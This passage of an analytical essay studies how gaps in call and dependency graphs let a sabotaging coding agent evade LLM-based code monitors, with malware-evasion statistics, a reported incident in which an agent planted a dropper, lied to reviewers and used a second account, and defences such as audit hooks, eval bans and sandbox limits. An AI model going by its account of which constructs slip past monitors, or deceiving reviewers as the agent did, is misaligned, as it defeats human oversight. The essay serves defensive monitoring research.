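| Gaps are hardest to detect | 98% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| The same, with the gaps repaired | 98% | 60% | 90% | 60% |

In the first situation, repairing the graph doesn't help against this saboteur, who would use a logic error anyway. In the third, the repair raises the detection rate by 20 points rather than 50, because the saboteur switches to the next-best option. So gaps in the graph matter against an informed saboteur only if u is the lowest detection rate available.

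A high v doesn't rule out the first situation. Suppose a test collection is mostly direct calls, of which 98% are detected, and about 4% logic errors, of which 30% are detected. The average detection rate outside the gaps is still 95%.

The comparison assumes that every option does the same harm, which is often false. A reversed comparison operator can delete the wrong reports in a program that already deletes reports, but it can't make the exporter send files to a stranger's server. That requires new code, which either appears in the graph or is hidden from it by one of these constructs. Logic errors are therefore a stronger alternative to them when the assigned task already involves the sensitive action. Otherwise, the saboteur has fewer alternatives.

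### Whether graphs are "difficult to obfuscate"

*Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to combine graphs with language models, says that control-flow graphs, call graphs and dependency graphs capture relationships "that are difficult to obfuscate". If so, u would be close to v. The survey gives no test or citation for this claim, but the exporter is enough to check it.

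The claim about structure is right for renaming. In the version of `export_report` that calls `delete_reports` directly, renaming the deleting function to `step_four` throughout the file changes neither the program's behaviour nor the edges of its call graph. A monitor that follows those edges still reaches the function that deletes reports. A monitor that depends on names, as GMLLM's behaviour rules do, may lose a clue.

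It is wrong for the lookup `globals()[action + "_reports"]`. Replacing the direct call with this lookup doesn't change the program's behavior, but the call is then missing from some tools' graphs. The code change is no larger than the renaming.

One system in the survey, a detector of malicious JavaScript called DeCoda, also suggests a narrower claim, that disguising code changes its graph. DeCoda has a language model restore the disguised code to a more normal form before it builds a graph and classifies it. The restoration would be unnecessary if the disguise left the graph intact. Jelodar and colleagues report F1 scores of around 94% to 97% for DeCoda.

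In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the public repository for JavaScript. One detector, ProfMal, builds a graph of each package's behaviour and runs the package to resolve calls that static analysis can't. It caught 77.45% of all the malicious packages, but 25.9% of those that check their environment before they act and 11.9% of those with defences against analysis.

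Guo and colleagues explain that ProfMal still derives its graph from the code that these techniques alter. ProfMal caught about 21 of the 81 packages in the first group and about five of the 42 in the second. Both groups are small, and other features of these packages may have contributed to the misses. Still, the result suggests that recording structure is not enough to make a graph robust.

### What authors of malicious packages have done

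Public malware shows what people have chosen when they wanted harmful code to survive on a package repository. Guo and colleagues searched each malicious npm package with 53 rules for eight kinds of evasion, and an expert reviewed every match. They found no evasion in 80.3% of the packages. Separately, they sorted the packages by what the harmful code does, and one category covers code that the program constructs and runs while it is running. The techniques closest to the subject of gaps were all uncommon:

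| Technique | Packages | Share of 6,420 |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised strings | 541 | 8.4% |
| Encoded text | 373 | 5.8% |
| Altered code structure | 309 | 4.8% |
| Code constructed at run time | 149 | 2.3% |
| Checks on the environment | 81 | 1.3% |

In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 370 Python packages drawn at random from a registry of malicious PyPI packages. They marked 2,962 instances of suspicious features, including 244 shell commands, 226 cases of encoded text, 81 uses of functions such as `eval` and `exec`, 70 conditions on running the harmful code and 46 imports with a constructed name.

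These figures count instances, and one package can contain many. So at most 81 of the 370 packages (22%) used `eval` or a similar function, and at most 46 (12%) used an import with a constructed name. Many of the conditions also have a mundane purpose. Ryan and colleagues describe them as checks for a particular operating system, which prevent errors on other systems and also make the code harder to catch in a test.

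Montaruli and colleagues found obfuscation in 40 of the 92 malicious packages that their detector caught on PyPI, about twice the share for npm. The two studies cover different repositories and define evasion differently, so the difference may not reflect attackers' habits. All 40 packages encoded text in Base64 or a similar format, and only one disguised a dynamic import.

Encoding text creates a gap in a graph only when the program runs the decoded text as code or uses it as the name of a function or module. If a program decodes a web address and opens it with an ordinary function call, the encoding defeats a scanner that searches for known addresses, but the call graph still contains the call. Encoding text, the most common technique in these collections, is therefore aimed mainly at tools that match text, and its frequency is weak evidence of whether attackers try to evade graph analysis.

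#### Why the rates are low

The people who wrote these packages rarely had a monitor to beat, which may explain why they seldom bothered with such constructs. Guo and colleagues attribute the lack of evasion to npm not scanning packages before publication, which lets simple attacks work. PyPI started a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and, according to Montaruli and colleagues, ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. An agent whose every change goes through a monitor has a much stronger reason to adapt.

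The trend over time fits this explanation. The share of malicious npm packages that use any evasion fell from 37.8% among those published up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024 and 2025. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers drop techniques that fail and move to places that tools do not inspect. In 1,362 packages, or 21.2%, the harmful commands are entirely in the installation settings, so even an accurate call graph of the JavaScript files would not show them.

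Installation scripts are the easiest way to run code on someone's machine, because npm runs them automatically. An attacker who had never heard of program graphs would have the same reason to use them, so their use doesn't necessarily show a preference for gaps in those graphs.

Most of the malicious Python code was also easy to locate. Ryan and colleagues found that 86% of the suspicious instances were in `setup.py`, which runs during installation, and that packages had an average of 1.05 malicious files each. A coding agent working on a large existing program can instead spread a change over several files that already have a purpose, and the monitor then depends more on a graph to connect them.

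#### Malware that nobody found

All three studies count only malware that somebody has detected, which makes hard-to-detect constructs look rarer than they are. If detection works as in the formula, their share among the detected cases is

hu / ((1 − h)v + hu)

If 30% of all sabotage goes through gaps, the earlier detection rates of 95% and 40% mean that only 15% of detected sabotage would go through them. A researcher who counts known cases would therefore underestimate the use of gaps by half.

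Guo and colleagues' own checks may have added to this effect. Their experts looked for malicious intent only at the places two scanners had flagged, and removed 1,367 packages as wrongly labelled. Most of these removals were probably correct, but the experts could also have removed a package whose harmful code lay elsewhere.

#### How much harder the constructs were to detect

The npm study also reports measured detection rates by type of behaviour. GuardDog, a scanner that uses fixed rules and traces data flows, caught more than 94% of packages that steal data or run commands, but only 7% of those that construct code at run time. If we use these figures for v and u, GuardDog detects about 92% of malware when 2.3% of it constructs code at run time, and 7% when all of it does.

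The gap between 94% and 7% is due to GuardDog rather than the construct, because its rules were never meant to cover such code, as Guo and colleagues explain. Packj, a much cruder scanner, exceeded 80% in 10 of the 11 behaviour categories by flagging any package that uses sensitive functions. It also flagged about 86% of the harmless packages, so few people could use it as a monitor.

IntelGuard is closer to a language-model monitor that reads source code. It gives a model parts of a package together with similar examples from reports on known malware. It detected 93.82% of the malicious packages overall. Across the eight evasion techniques, it detected an average of 81.3%, and at least 66.7% for each one. Evasion lowered its detection rate by much less than in the illustration. Its advantage could shrink with sabotage by a coding agent, because the reports may not include a similar case.

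Fewer tools caught packages with two or three evasion techniques than packages with one, but packages with four or more were the ones that most tools caught. Heavily disguised code has unusual statistical properties and needs a lot of visible decoding code. This supports the argument that such constructs attract attention, but it is weak evidence about a single well-placed lookup in otherwise normal code.

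### A pull request from an AI agent

People write malicious packages, sometimes with tools, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

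In the most serious case, SC Media (2026) reports that an agent running Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing a dropper, a program that installs other malware. A computer science student noticed the dropper and warned the project's maintainer. The agent then altered the code, said the harmful part was left over from private testing, and used a second account to vouch for the first.

The student began to doubt his own judgement, ran the code in a sandbox, and confirmed that it was malicious. He told Reuters that he had believed throughout that he was arguing with a person (NDTV, *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*). The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

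The incident shows that a capable agent can attempt this kind of sabotage without being told to, and that it can change its approach when a reviewer objects. Both findings make it look unsafe to assume that h is fixed. But as far as is known, the agent only tried to persuade a human, and it faced no graph-augmented monitor, so it never had to choose between a gap in the graph and a visible call.

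AISI's summary doesn't describe the constructs that carried the malicious code. Droppers often fetch their second part from elsewhere, which would put that part outside any graph of the pull request. Since this is common in droppers, it wouldn't be a sign that the agent planned to evade graphs. The agent was also trying to solve a hacking exercise, not doing everyday coding, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions or how far the agent believed its targets were real.

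### Developers who work with a sabotaging agent

A saboteur doesn't need a gap in the static graphs if reviewers hardly read the code. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (ICML 2026), more than 100 participants worked on a programming task of about five hours with an agent that was also trying to complete a hidden harmful task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. The sabotage went undetected by 94% of the developers, which the paper attributes to minimal code review, plausible cover stories and too much trust in the agent.

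In one version of the experiment, a safety monitor warned the developers. The warnings reduced successful attacks, but 56% of the participants still accepted the malicious code. When people can ignore a monitor, its detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of sabotage it prevents. If 44% of warnings led to a rejection, a monitor that detected 95% of the sabotage would stop about 42% of it, and a monitor that detected 40% would stop about 18%.

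These outcomes show that agents could often succeed against people who had the source code in front of them, so the 94% can't be attributed to an edge missing from the graph. They also weaken the argument that odd-looking code gives a saboteur away, because that happens only if a person looks at the code, or a monitor does and people heed its warnings. The outcomes don't show which constructs an agent prefers.

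### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have let a capable agent choose between visible sabotage and sabotage hidden in a graph's gaps, and then measured detection for each. The closest result is in *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats*. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor given the code change and an information-flow graph missed 3.5% of successful sabotage, compared with 11.6% for a monitor given only the code change. This suggests that a graph can help against a sabotaging agent, but the result concerns server and network configuration, and an overall rate doesn't show how often the monitor misses sabotage hidden in a gap.

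For a fair test, researchers could take 100 ordinary programming tasks with automatic checks and prepare eight solutions to each. One solution would only do the task. The other seven would also produce a harmless stand-in for sabotage, such as a call to a `delete_reports` function that only prints a line. One of the seven would make the call directly, five would each use a different kind of gap in the graphs, and one would reach the same result through a logic error. All eight would pass the automatic checks, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting broken programs.

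Some of the honest solutions need the same constructs, for example to load plugins or read a feature flag. If none of them did, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every `getattr`.

The same language model would then judge all the programs in four set-ups, seeing the source alone, the graph alone, both, or the code selected by a graph. The researchers would choose the alarm threshold for each set-up so that all four flag the same share of honest programs, for instance 1%. Otherwise a set-up could look better just because it raises more alarms.

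Each graph-based set-up would judge every program twice, first with the graph that the tool produced and then with one that the researchers had completed by hand. For a branch that depends on the environment, the completed graph would also record when the branch runs. The source text stays the same, so

cost of the gap = detection rate with the completed graph − detection rate with the tool's graph

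This separates the effect of the missing information from the effect of the construct looking suspicious. If the missing information barely lowers detection by monitors that read the source, the model is making up for the incomplete graph. If it lowers detection a lot, but these constructs are still detected more often than logic errors, the incomplete graph is a real weakness, but logic errors are a better option for an informed saboteur.

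Testing 100 programs of each kind is enough to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 60%, but not from one of 45%. The researchers need to keep the results separate for each kind of gap and each set-up. The lowest of many measured rates tends to be too low by chance, so they should measure it again on new tasks.

The first stage gives v and the different values of u, but not h. To measure h, a second stage would have an agent write the sabotage itself, in an isolated environment and with the same harmless stand-in. The prompt would not mention a monitor in the first group of runs. In the second group it would mention a monitor that reads code, and in the third it would explain that the monitor uses a graph and what the graph leaves out. If the share of sabotage in the graph's gaps rises from the first group to the third, the agent is choosing those gaps. If the sabotage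 shifts towards logic errors instead, repairing the graph would do little against that agent.

The agent may also choose a construct that the monitor detects easily, so the researchers should report the detection rate for its actual choices next to the lowest rate it could have achieved. They should count only sabotage attempts that work, since a weak or unwilling agent would make any monitor look good. Even then, an agent that sabotages because an experimenter asked it to may not behave like one that has its own reasons.

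The detailed results would also help attackers, since they would show which constructs a monitor detects least often. Researchers could publish the study design and overall findings, and give each tool's detection rates to its developers first.

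## Reporting and closing the gaps in a graph

An incomplete graph is less harmful if the tool tells the monitor where the gaps are. For example, if the tool reports that one call in `export_report` has an unknown target, the monitor can tell which line to read. Tools often have this information when they fail to resolve a call, but discard it.

### Adding warnings to tools that give none

CGRizz, which Rafieian and colleagues used to trace missing calls in WALA, OPAL and Soot, also makes these three tools report their own gaps. During training, it goes through missing calls one at a time:

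1. The software builds a program's static call graph, records the calls made in a run, and lists the recorded calls that the static graph lacks.
2. For one of these calls, a language-model agent reads the program, the source code of the analysis tool, and up to five recorded paths that lead to the call. It proposes a cause, which consists of a pattern in the program and the place in the tool that fails to handle it.
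3. Another agent writes a small program that should reproduce the missing call.
4. A further agent writes code that detects the pattern while a program runs. This code has to flag the original missing call. It also has to find the pattern in the small program, and the tool has to miss the call there too.
5. The last agent inserts a print statement into the tool at the suspected place. The statement has to fire when the tool analyses the small program.

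CGRizz accepts the proposed cause only if the evidence from the run-time detection, the small program and the warning all agrees. If a check fails, the agents get feedback and can try again a limited number of times. In the OPAL example with the class name in a variable, the print statement goes where OPAL receives "none" instead of a name. All the accepted warnings then go into one modified build of the tool, which can analyse a new program without running it.

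Of the 151 causes that CGRizz validated with these checks, 83 needed at least one round of feedback, and in 29 cases the agent had to revise its report. Each missing call took about half an hour with Claude Opus 4.8. To save time, CGRizz reran the detection code on the other programs and grouped missing calls that showed the same pattern. This explained another 1,227 of the 1,459 missing calls and left 81 unexplained.

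Rafieian and colleagues checked the 151 causes by hand and judged all of them correct. Grouping was less reliable. When CGRizz reanalysed 100 grouped calls from scratch, it found the same cause as grouping had for 86 of them.

#### How many gaps the warnings find

The main result is that warnings learned from some programs covered between 74% and 92% of the missing calls in others:

| Tool | Missing calls covered in held-out programs | Causes flagged in eight new programs |
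|---|---|---|
| WALA | 74.0% (± 30.0) | 5 of 6 |
| Soot | 82.2% (± 10.2) | 9 of 12 |
| OPAL | 92.3% (± 5.1) | 9 of 11 |

Rafieian and colleagues estimated the middle column without running the modified tools. They counted a missing call as covered if its group also contained a call from a training program. The last column comes from running the modified tools, so it is better evidence, but it is based on few cases and counts causes rather than calls. Together, the tools flagged 23 of 29 causes (79%).

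All of these programs were benign Java code, and the warnings depend heavily on the programs used for training. Warnings learned only from a suite of small test programs would have covered just 2.9% of the missing calls in real applications. A hostile author could cause a similar drop in coverage by using an unusual pattern.

The figures also leave out calls that start inside Java's own library and methods the Java virtual machine calls by itself. The tool can warn only about code it reaches. If the exporter loads `cleanup.py` under a computed name, the tool may warn about the import, but it can't warn about a second computed name inside `cleanup.py` until someone adds that file to the analysis.

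Rafieian and colleagues don't report how many warnings were false alarms. They argue that a warning without a matching missing call may still be right, because the recorded runs may not have made the call. That is a fair reason, but the number matters a great deal to a monitor's operator. Some warnings were certainly too broad. One kind could fire whenever a tool had found no object that a method call might act on, whatever the reason.

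### Labels for code that a tool can't analyse

Google (2023) introduced Capslock, a tool for the Go language that follows the call graph from a package to privileged operations in Go's standard library, such as opening a file or a network connection. It reports each kind of operation as a "capability". When it meets code that it can't follow, it reports that as a capability too, because capabilities should not go missing without the user being told, according to Google's *Caveats*, a page of the tool's documentation.

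| What Capslock meets | Capability it reports |
|---|---|
| reflection it can't follow | REFLECT |
| a call that starts another program | EXEC |
| a call into C code | CGO |
| a call into assembly code | ARBITRARY_EXECUTION |
| pointers that can bypass Go's type checks | UNSAFE_POINTER |
| another call path it couldn't analyse | UNANALYZED |

If the exporter were a Go program that called `delete_reports` by reflection, Capslock would list REFLECT among its capabilities, and the monitor would know that the rest of the list might be incomplete. A direct call would be harder to notice in the list, because Google's definitions count both writing and deleting a file as FILES, which the exporter would have anyway.

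Capslock's labels don't cover everything. The tool doesn't report when two parts of a Go program write to the same variable at the same time, which can cause arbitrary behaviour. Users can also mark functions as SAFE, which stops the analysis there. The Go package documentation site, pkg.go.dev, lists an option that suppresses the UNANALYZED label. A monitor therefore needs to check the tool's settings before relying on a missing label.

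Other tools make unknown code harder to notice. When Soot can't find a class that a program mentions, it can create a "phantom class", a placeholder whose methods are empty (Bodden, Sewe and colleagues, *Taming Reflection*, 2010). The graph then has a node, but a search that reaches it finds nothing further. When that paper was published, Soot's call-graph component ignored `Method.invoke`, the standard way to call a Java method by reflection, and a warning about this was optional.

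*Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) reports that GitHub's CodeQL analyses only an application's own JavaScript and relies on models, typically written by hand, for the libraries it uses. This keeps the analysis fast enough for large projects. But if a model omits something the library does, the application's code may contain no unusual call that would prompt a warning. Joern has a related problem, since PolyFlow had to add many of the edges missing from Joern's graphs.

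Chakraborty and colleagues point out that reading a property in JavaScript can run a function, called a getter, and Python has the same feature. A tool that treats `report.total` as an ordinary value records no call there, so it can't mark the call as unresolved.

### The cost of flagging every unresolved call

Suppose a coding agent submits 1,000 changes. Fifty honest ones and two acts of sabotage contain a call that the tool can't resolve, and the tool's warnings cover 80% of such changes. If the monitor treats every warning as suspicious, it flags on average

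0.8 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 41.6 changes

of which 1.6, or 3.8%, are sabotage. At 20 minutes per change, a reviewer would spend about 14 hours on these reports.

Better coverage wouldn't improve that percentage. Let H be the number of honest changes with such calls, S the number of acts of sabotage, and let a and b be the shares of each that the warnings cover. Then

share of flagged changes that are sabotage = bS / (aH + bS)

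If a and b are equal, they cancel, and the share is S / (H + S) whatever the coverage. If the warnings cover hostile code less well than honest code, the share falls:

| Coverage of honest changes | Coverage of sabotage | Changes flagged | Share that is sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 41.6 | 3.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 52.0 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 40% | 40.8 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 0% | 40.0 | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but ordinary code contains many such constructs. deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc* gives Capslock's counts for a 2023 version of gRPC, a widely used library for calls between programs. It lists 139 direct and 1,780 indirect cases of UNANALYZED, and 174 direct and 1,707 indirect cases of REFLECT. deps.dev's *golang.org/x/text* lists 197 direct and 232 indirect cases of UNANALYZED for a library that handles text. Capslock reports seven capabilities when run on itself, including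 EXEC, REFLECT and UNANALYZED, and Google uses this result as an example of signals that are not malicious.

*DroidRA* (Li, Bissyandé and colleagues) reports that Android developers use reflection heavily for legitimate reasons, but also to a significant extent to hide malicious actions. A warning should therefore be treated as a reason to look closer, not as a verdict. For most of the 42 changes, a closer look can be a second request to a language model that includes the source of the function containing the call and of the functions it might reach. These requests cost far less than paying a person for 14 hours of work.

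#### Flagging only what is new

A monitor can also compare a program's capabilities before and after a change. According to deps.dev, an unexpected new capability in an update may signal risk. git-pkgs offers a check called capcheck, which runs Capslock and fails when a package gains capabilities. The *depcaps* tool, described on pkg.go.dev, instead checks dependencies against a list of capabilities that the developers accept, either for the whole project or for individual packages.

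In the example with 1,000 changes, suppose 45 of the 50 honest ones touch packages that already use reflection, and both acts of sabotage introduce it to a package for the first time. With full coverage, the check flags five honest changes and two acts of sabotage, so 29% of its alarms are correct. But if the saboteur works in a package that already has the capability, the set doesn't grow and the check passes. Existing programs have many such packages, as the counts for gRPC suggest.

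### What a run can add to the graph

When a warning marks a target as unknown, running the program can show what the target is, at least for that run. The three methods below differ in what they run and what they record.

#### TamiFlex: a log of reflective calls

TamiFlex, a tool by Bodden and colleagues, runs a Java program with extra code inside the methods that perform reflection. Whenever a reflective call succeeds, TamiFlex logs its target, the calling method and, if available, the line number. For example, one log entry for a document formatter records that `iterate` called `startFOP` at line 41 through `Method.invoke`. TamiFlex also saves every class the program loads, including any it generates while running, so it can fill in missing nodes as well as missing edges in the graph.

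A modified version of Soot then reads the log and adds an edge exactly where the call happened. For other analysis tools, a component called the Booster writes the logged calls into a copy of the program as ordinary calls, as Eric Bodden (2010) announced in *TamiFlex 1.1 released*.

Bodden and colleagues tested the method on 14 Java programs. For 12 of the programs, they could compare the resulting graph with a full recording of the calls, and the graph contained every recorded call. TamiFlex usually slowed the programs by less than 10%, although one program that made nearly 700,000 reflective calls took more than twice as long in one measurement.

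The graph is complete only for the runs that someone recorded. With a small input, the log for the code editor Eclipse contained 387 entries, and repeating the same run nine times added none. A larger input produced 593. If a call happens in a fraction q of all runs, the chance that n independent recordings all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a call happens in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded runs all miss it. A call behind the exporter's date test never runs before 2027. If that call also uses a computed name, the static graph lacks the edge, and recordings made before then can't supply it.

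When the log has no entry for a reflective call, the modified Soot by default adds no edge. It can also insert a guard that prints a message or stops the program if a later run reaches the call. A guard that stops the program is useful to a monitor because it keeps the program from using a path that the analysis missed. However, Soot adds guards only to calls that have no entry. For example, a Java version of the exporter might take its handler from `report.json`, which names a harmless function during the recording. The log then has an entry for the call, so Soot adds no guard to stop the program if someone later changes the name to `delete_reports`.

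*Taming Reflection* (Bodden, Sewe and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the work, calls the method "a partial but often effective solution". That seems accurate for its original purpose, analysing programs whose authors had no reason to make them behave differently during a recording.

#### Approximate interpretation: running functions without their inputs

Tests run only the functions that their inputs reach. Laursen and colleagues avoid this limit for JavaScript with approximate interpretation, which loads each module and then runs its functions directly, including ones that no test calls. It replaces every unknown argument with a stand-in object. Reading a property of this object returns the object itself, and calling it does nothing. The method also substitutes harmless versions for functions that would access files, the network or other programs, and it stops long loops and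 deep call chains.

While the code runs, the software collects hints about properties with computed names. A write hint has three parts:

(where the program created the object, the property's name, where it created the stored value)

Suppose a library creates an empty object on line 35, then loops over the words `get`, `post` and `put` and stores a function from line 38 under each name. The first hint is (35, `get`, 38). When the static analysis finds a call to `get` on that object, it can add an edge from the call to the function on line 38. Web libraries often set up their functions this way, and observing one run is enough because the setup is the same every time.

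A Python version of this method could resolve the exporter's lookup `globals()[action + "_reports"]` to `delete_reports` when the code sets `action = "delete"`, even if `config` is unknown. It could not resolve the lookup that uses `config["handler"]`, because that name comes from the stand-in, so there is nothing to record.

On 36 JavaScript projects with recorded test runs, the hints raised average graph recall from 75.9% to 88.1% and lowered precision by only 1.5%. The extra step took between 0.6 and 51 seconds per program. For one web library, recall rose from 40.1% to 98.0%. For another project, kraken-js, it rose only from 37.1% to 41.6%, because the static analysis entirely missed some modules whose names the program computed. Laursen and colleagues think their method could collect module names too.

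Laursen and colleagues also looked at 447 known vulnerabilities in the libraries that these projects use. The original graphs showed 52 of them as reachable, and the improved graphs showed 55. The 12-point gain in recall therefore changed the result for three vulnerabilities. A monitor that checks whether particular functions are reachable could benefit just as little, or it could benefit more if the code's author chose a call that only the hints reveal.

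The software visited 60% of the functions. Even in a function it visits, some code may not run, because a test such as the exporter's date test selects one branch and skips the other. Laursen and colleagues suggest forcing the skipped branches to run as well, but they have not yet done so. Their software executes text passed to `eval`, but it doesn't record where functions created in that text come from, so those functions still have no nodes.

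#### Python's audit hooks

Python itself can report some of these constructs as they happen. Since version 3.8, it has had audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls just before or during certain operations. Dower (2018), who proposed them in *PEP 578*, lists events that suit several of the gaps:

| What the program does | What the hook receives |
|---|---|
| runs text with `exec` or `eval` | the text or its parsed form, then the compiled code |
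| imports a module | the module's name |
| replaces a method of a class | the class, the method's name and the new value |
| replaces a function in a module | nothing |
| looks up a function in `globals()` | nothing |
| connects to another machine | the address |

For `exec(config["step"])`, the hook receives the text that was unavailable to static analysis. An analyst can parse this text and add the missing nodes to the graph. The hook can also stop the operation by raising an error, so a monitor could inspect the text before it runs.

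The empty rows are just as important. Assigning to a class attribute, as in `Report.save = preview_save`, raises an event, but assigning to a module attribute, as in `exporter.write_file = preview`, doesn't, although the effect on the graph is the same. The hooks also don't report ordinary function calls, so they can't produce a call graph. Like TamiFlex, they report only what the program does during the observed run.

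Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass audit hooks installed from Python code. Security-sensitive hooks must be installed through Python's C interface before Python starts, and the operator should remove modules that can change memory directly. This requires maintaining a custom build of Python. Dower reports that the mechanism has almost no effect on speed while no hooks are active, but he gives no figure for how much a hook that inspects every event slows a program.

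### Forbidding what the graph can't show

An operator can restrict the code until the graph represents it accurately, instead of improving the graph. This suits coding agents better than most human teams, because an agent can rewrite a rejected change in minutes.

#### Bans on eval and on patching

The simplest rule is to reject any change that calls `eval` or `exec`. Studies of JavaScript and R found that many ordinary uses of `eval` can be replaced, but some programs generate code for good reasons and would need exceptions, each requiring a reviewer.

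Checking the source text doesn't fully enforce the rule, since a program can call the same function under another name. Removing the feature from Python isn't practical either. Dower notes that Python needs to compile text to import modules from source, so removing that ability also breaks imports. If any of it remains, a program has too many indirect ways to reach it. A ban therefore works best with an audit hook that stops the program when it runs text as code outside an import.

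A similar rule could reject assignments that replace a function in another module or class. The rule would need an exception for test code and measuring tools that the deployed program never loads.

#### Constant names for imports

Another rule requires every import to name its module in the source. Laursen and colleagues observe that most imports in real JavaScript programs already do. The main cost falls on programs with plugins, which have to list them:

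```python
import cleanup
import mail

PLUGINS = {"cleanup": cleanup.run, "mail": mail.run}

def run_plugin(config):
    PLUGINS[config["plugin"]](config["out"])
```

The settings still decide which plugin runs, but a tool can now read both files and draw an edge to each `run`. The drawback for the developers is that users can no longer add a plugin by copying a file into a folder. Adding one now requires a code change, which the monitor can review.

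The rule doesn't cover calls by computed name inside the modules. For those, an operator can require the same kind of table or ask for a rewrite. Rafieian and colleagues tested such rewrites by giving a coding agent the CGRizz reports for 47 missing calls in real applications and telling it to remove the cause without changing what the program does. It succeeded in 30 cases (64%). A separate agent wrote tests for the changed code, and a rewrite counted as a success only if the call was no longer missing from the graph.

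One rewrite replaced a hidden choice of network connection type with an explicit one and recovered 31 missing edges. Another replaced a call that returns every member of a set with a written list of them. The tool could then follow the code, but a developer who later adds a member must remember to update the list. The other 17 cases depended on library functions that the agent couldn't safely replace, or on behaviour that nobody can determine without running the program.

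These obstacles arose by accident in code written in good faith. Requiring a rewrite would at least make a hostile agent either expose the call in the graph or remove it from the program. It wouldn't stop the agent from using a reversed comparison or another logic error instead.

#### Limits on processes and the network

The operating system can block a flow that the graph misses, because data has to pass through it to leave the program. The original exporter only needs to read `report.json` and write one file, so an operator can deny it network access and permission to start other programs. The statement "this export can't send data to another machine" is then true even if the call graph has many gaps, as long as the limits work and no other program passes the data on.

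In 0DIN's demonstration, a network allowlist could have kept the script from fetching its command, but only if it also covered DNS lookups, because the command arrived in a DNS reply.

Somebody has to write and update a list of permissions for every program. Build steps often download packages, and tests often start other programs, so a strict limit can break ordinary work. Google planned to let the maintainers of Go packages declare the capabilities their packages need and restrict the packages to those, which would move part of this work to the people who know the code. Permissions for a whole process are easier to enforce but coarser, because letting one function use the network lets every function in the process use it.

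Limits also can't block only the harmful uses of a channel that the program needs. The version of the exporter that sends jobs to a queue must be allowed to reach the broker, and a worker whose job is deletion must be allowed to delete. The operator can restrict the worker to one folder, but not to the reports that the user wanted deleted.

### Measures for each kind of gap

These measures work least well on conditions that test the environment. Trigger detectors can list these conditions, and an operator can make some of them constant by setting fixed values for build options and environment variables, but nobody can hold the date constant. For conditions that differ between platforms, git-pkgs recommends a separate capability check for Linux, macOS and Windows.

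| Kind of gap | Reporting | Evidence from a run | Restriction | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing edge | warning at the unresolved call | logged targets, hints from forced runs | tables of permitted functions | targets that no run reached and patterns without a warning |
| Missing node | label for generated or unread code | saved classes, text and module names from audit hooks | ban on `eval`, constant import names | text that arrives after the review |
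| Outdated edge | usually none, because the tool found a target | audit events for changes to classes | ban on replacing functions outside tests | changes to modules, which raise no event |
| Branch with an unknown condition | list of tests on the environment, one report per platform | only the branches taken in that run | fixed build options and environment variables | dates, and whether the guarded action is appropriate |
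| Flow that leaves the graph | label for other programs and native code | records of connections and started programs | limits on processes, files and network access | misuse of a permitted channel |
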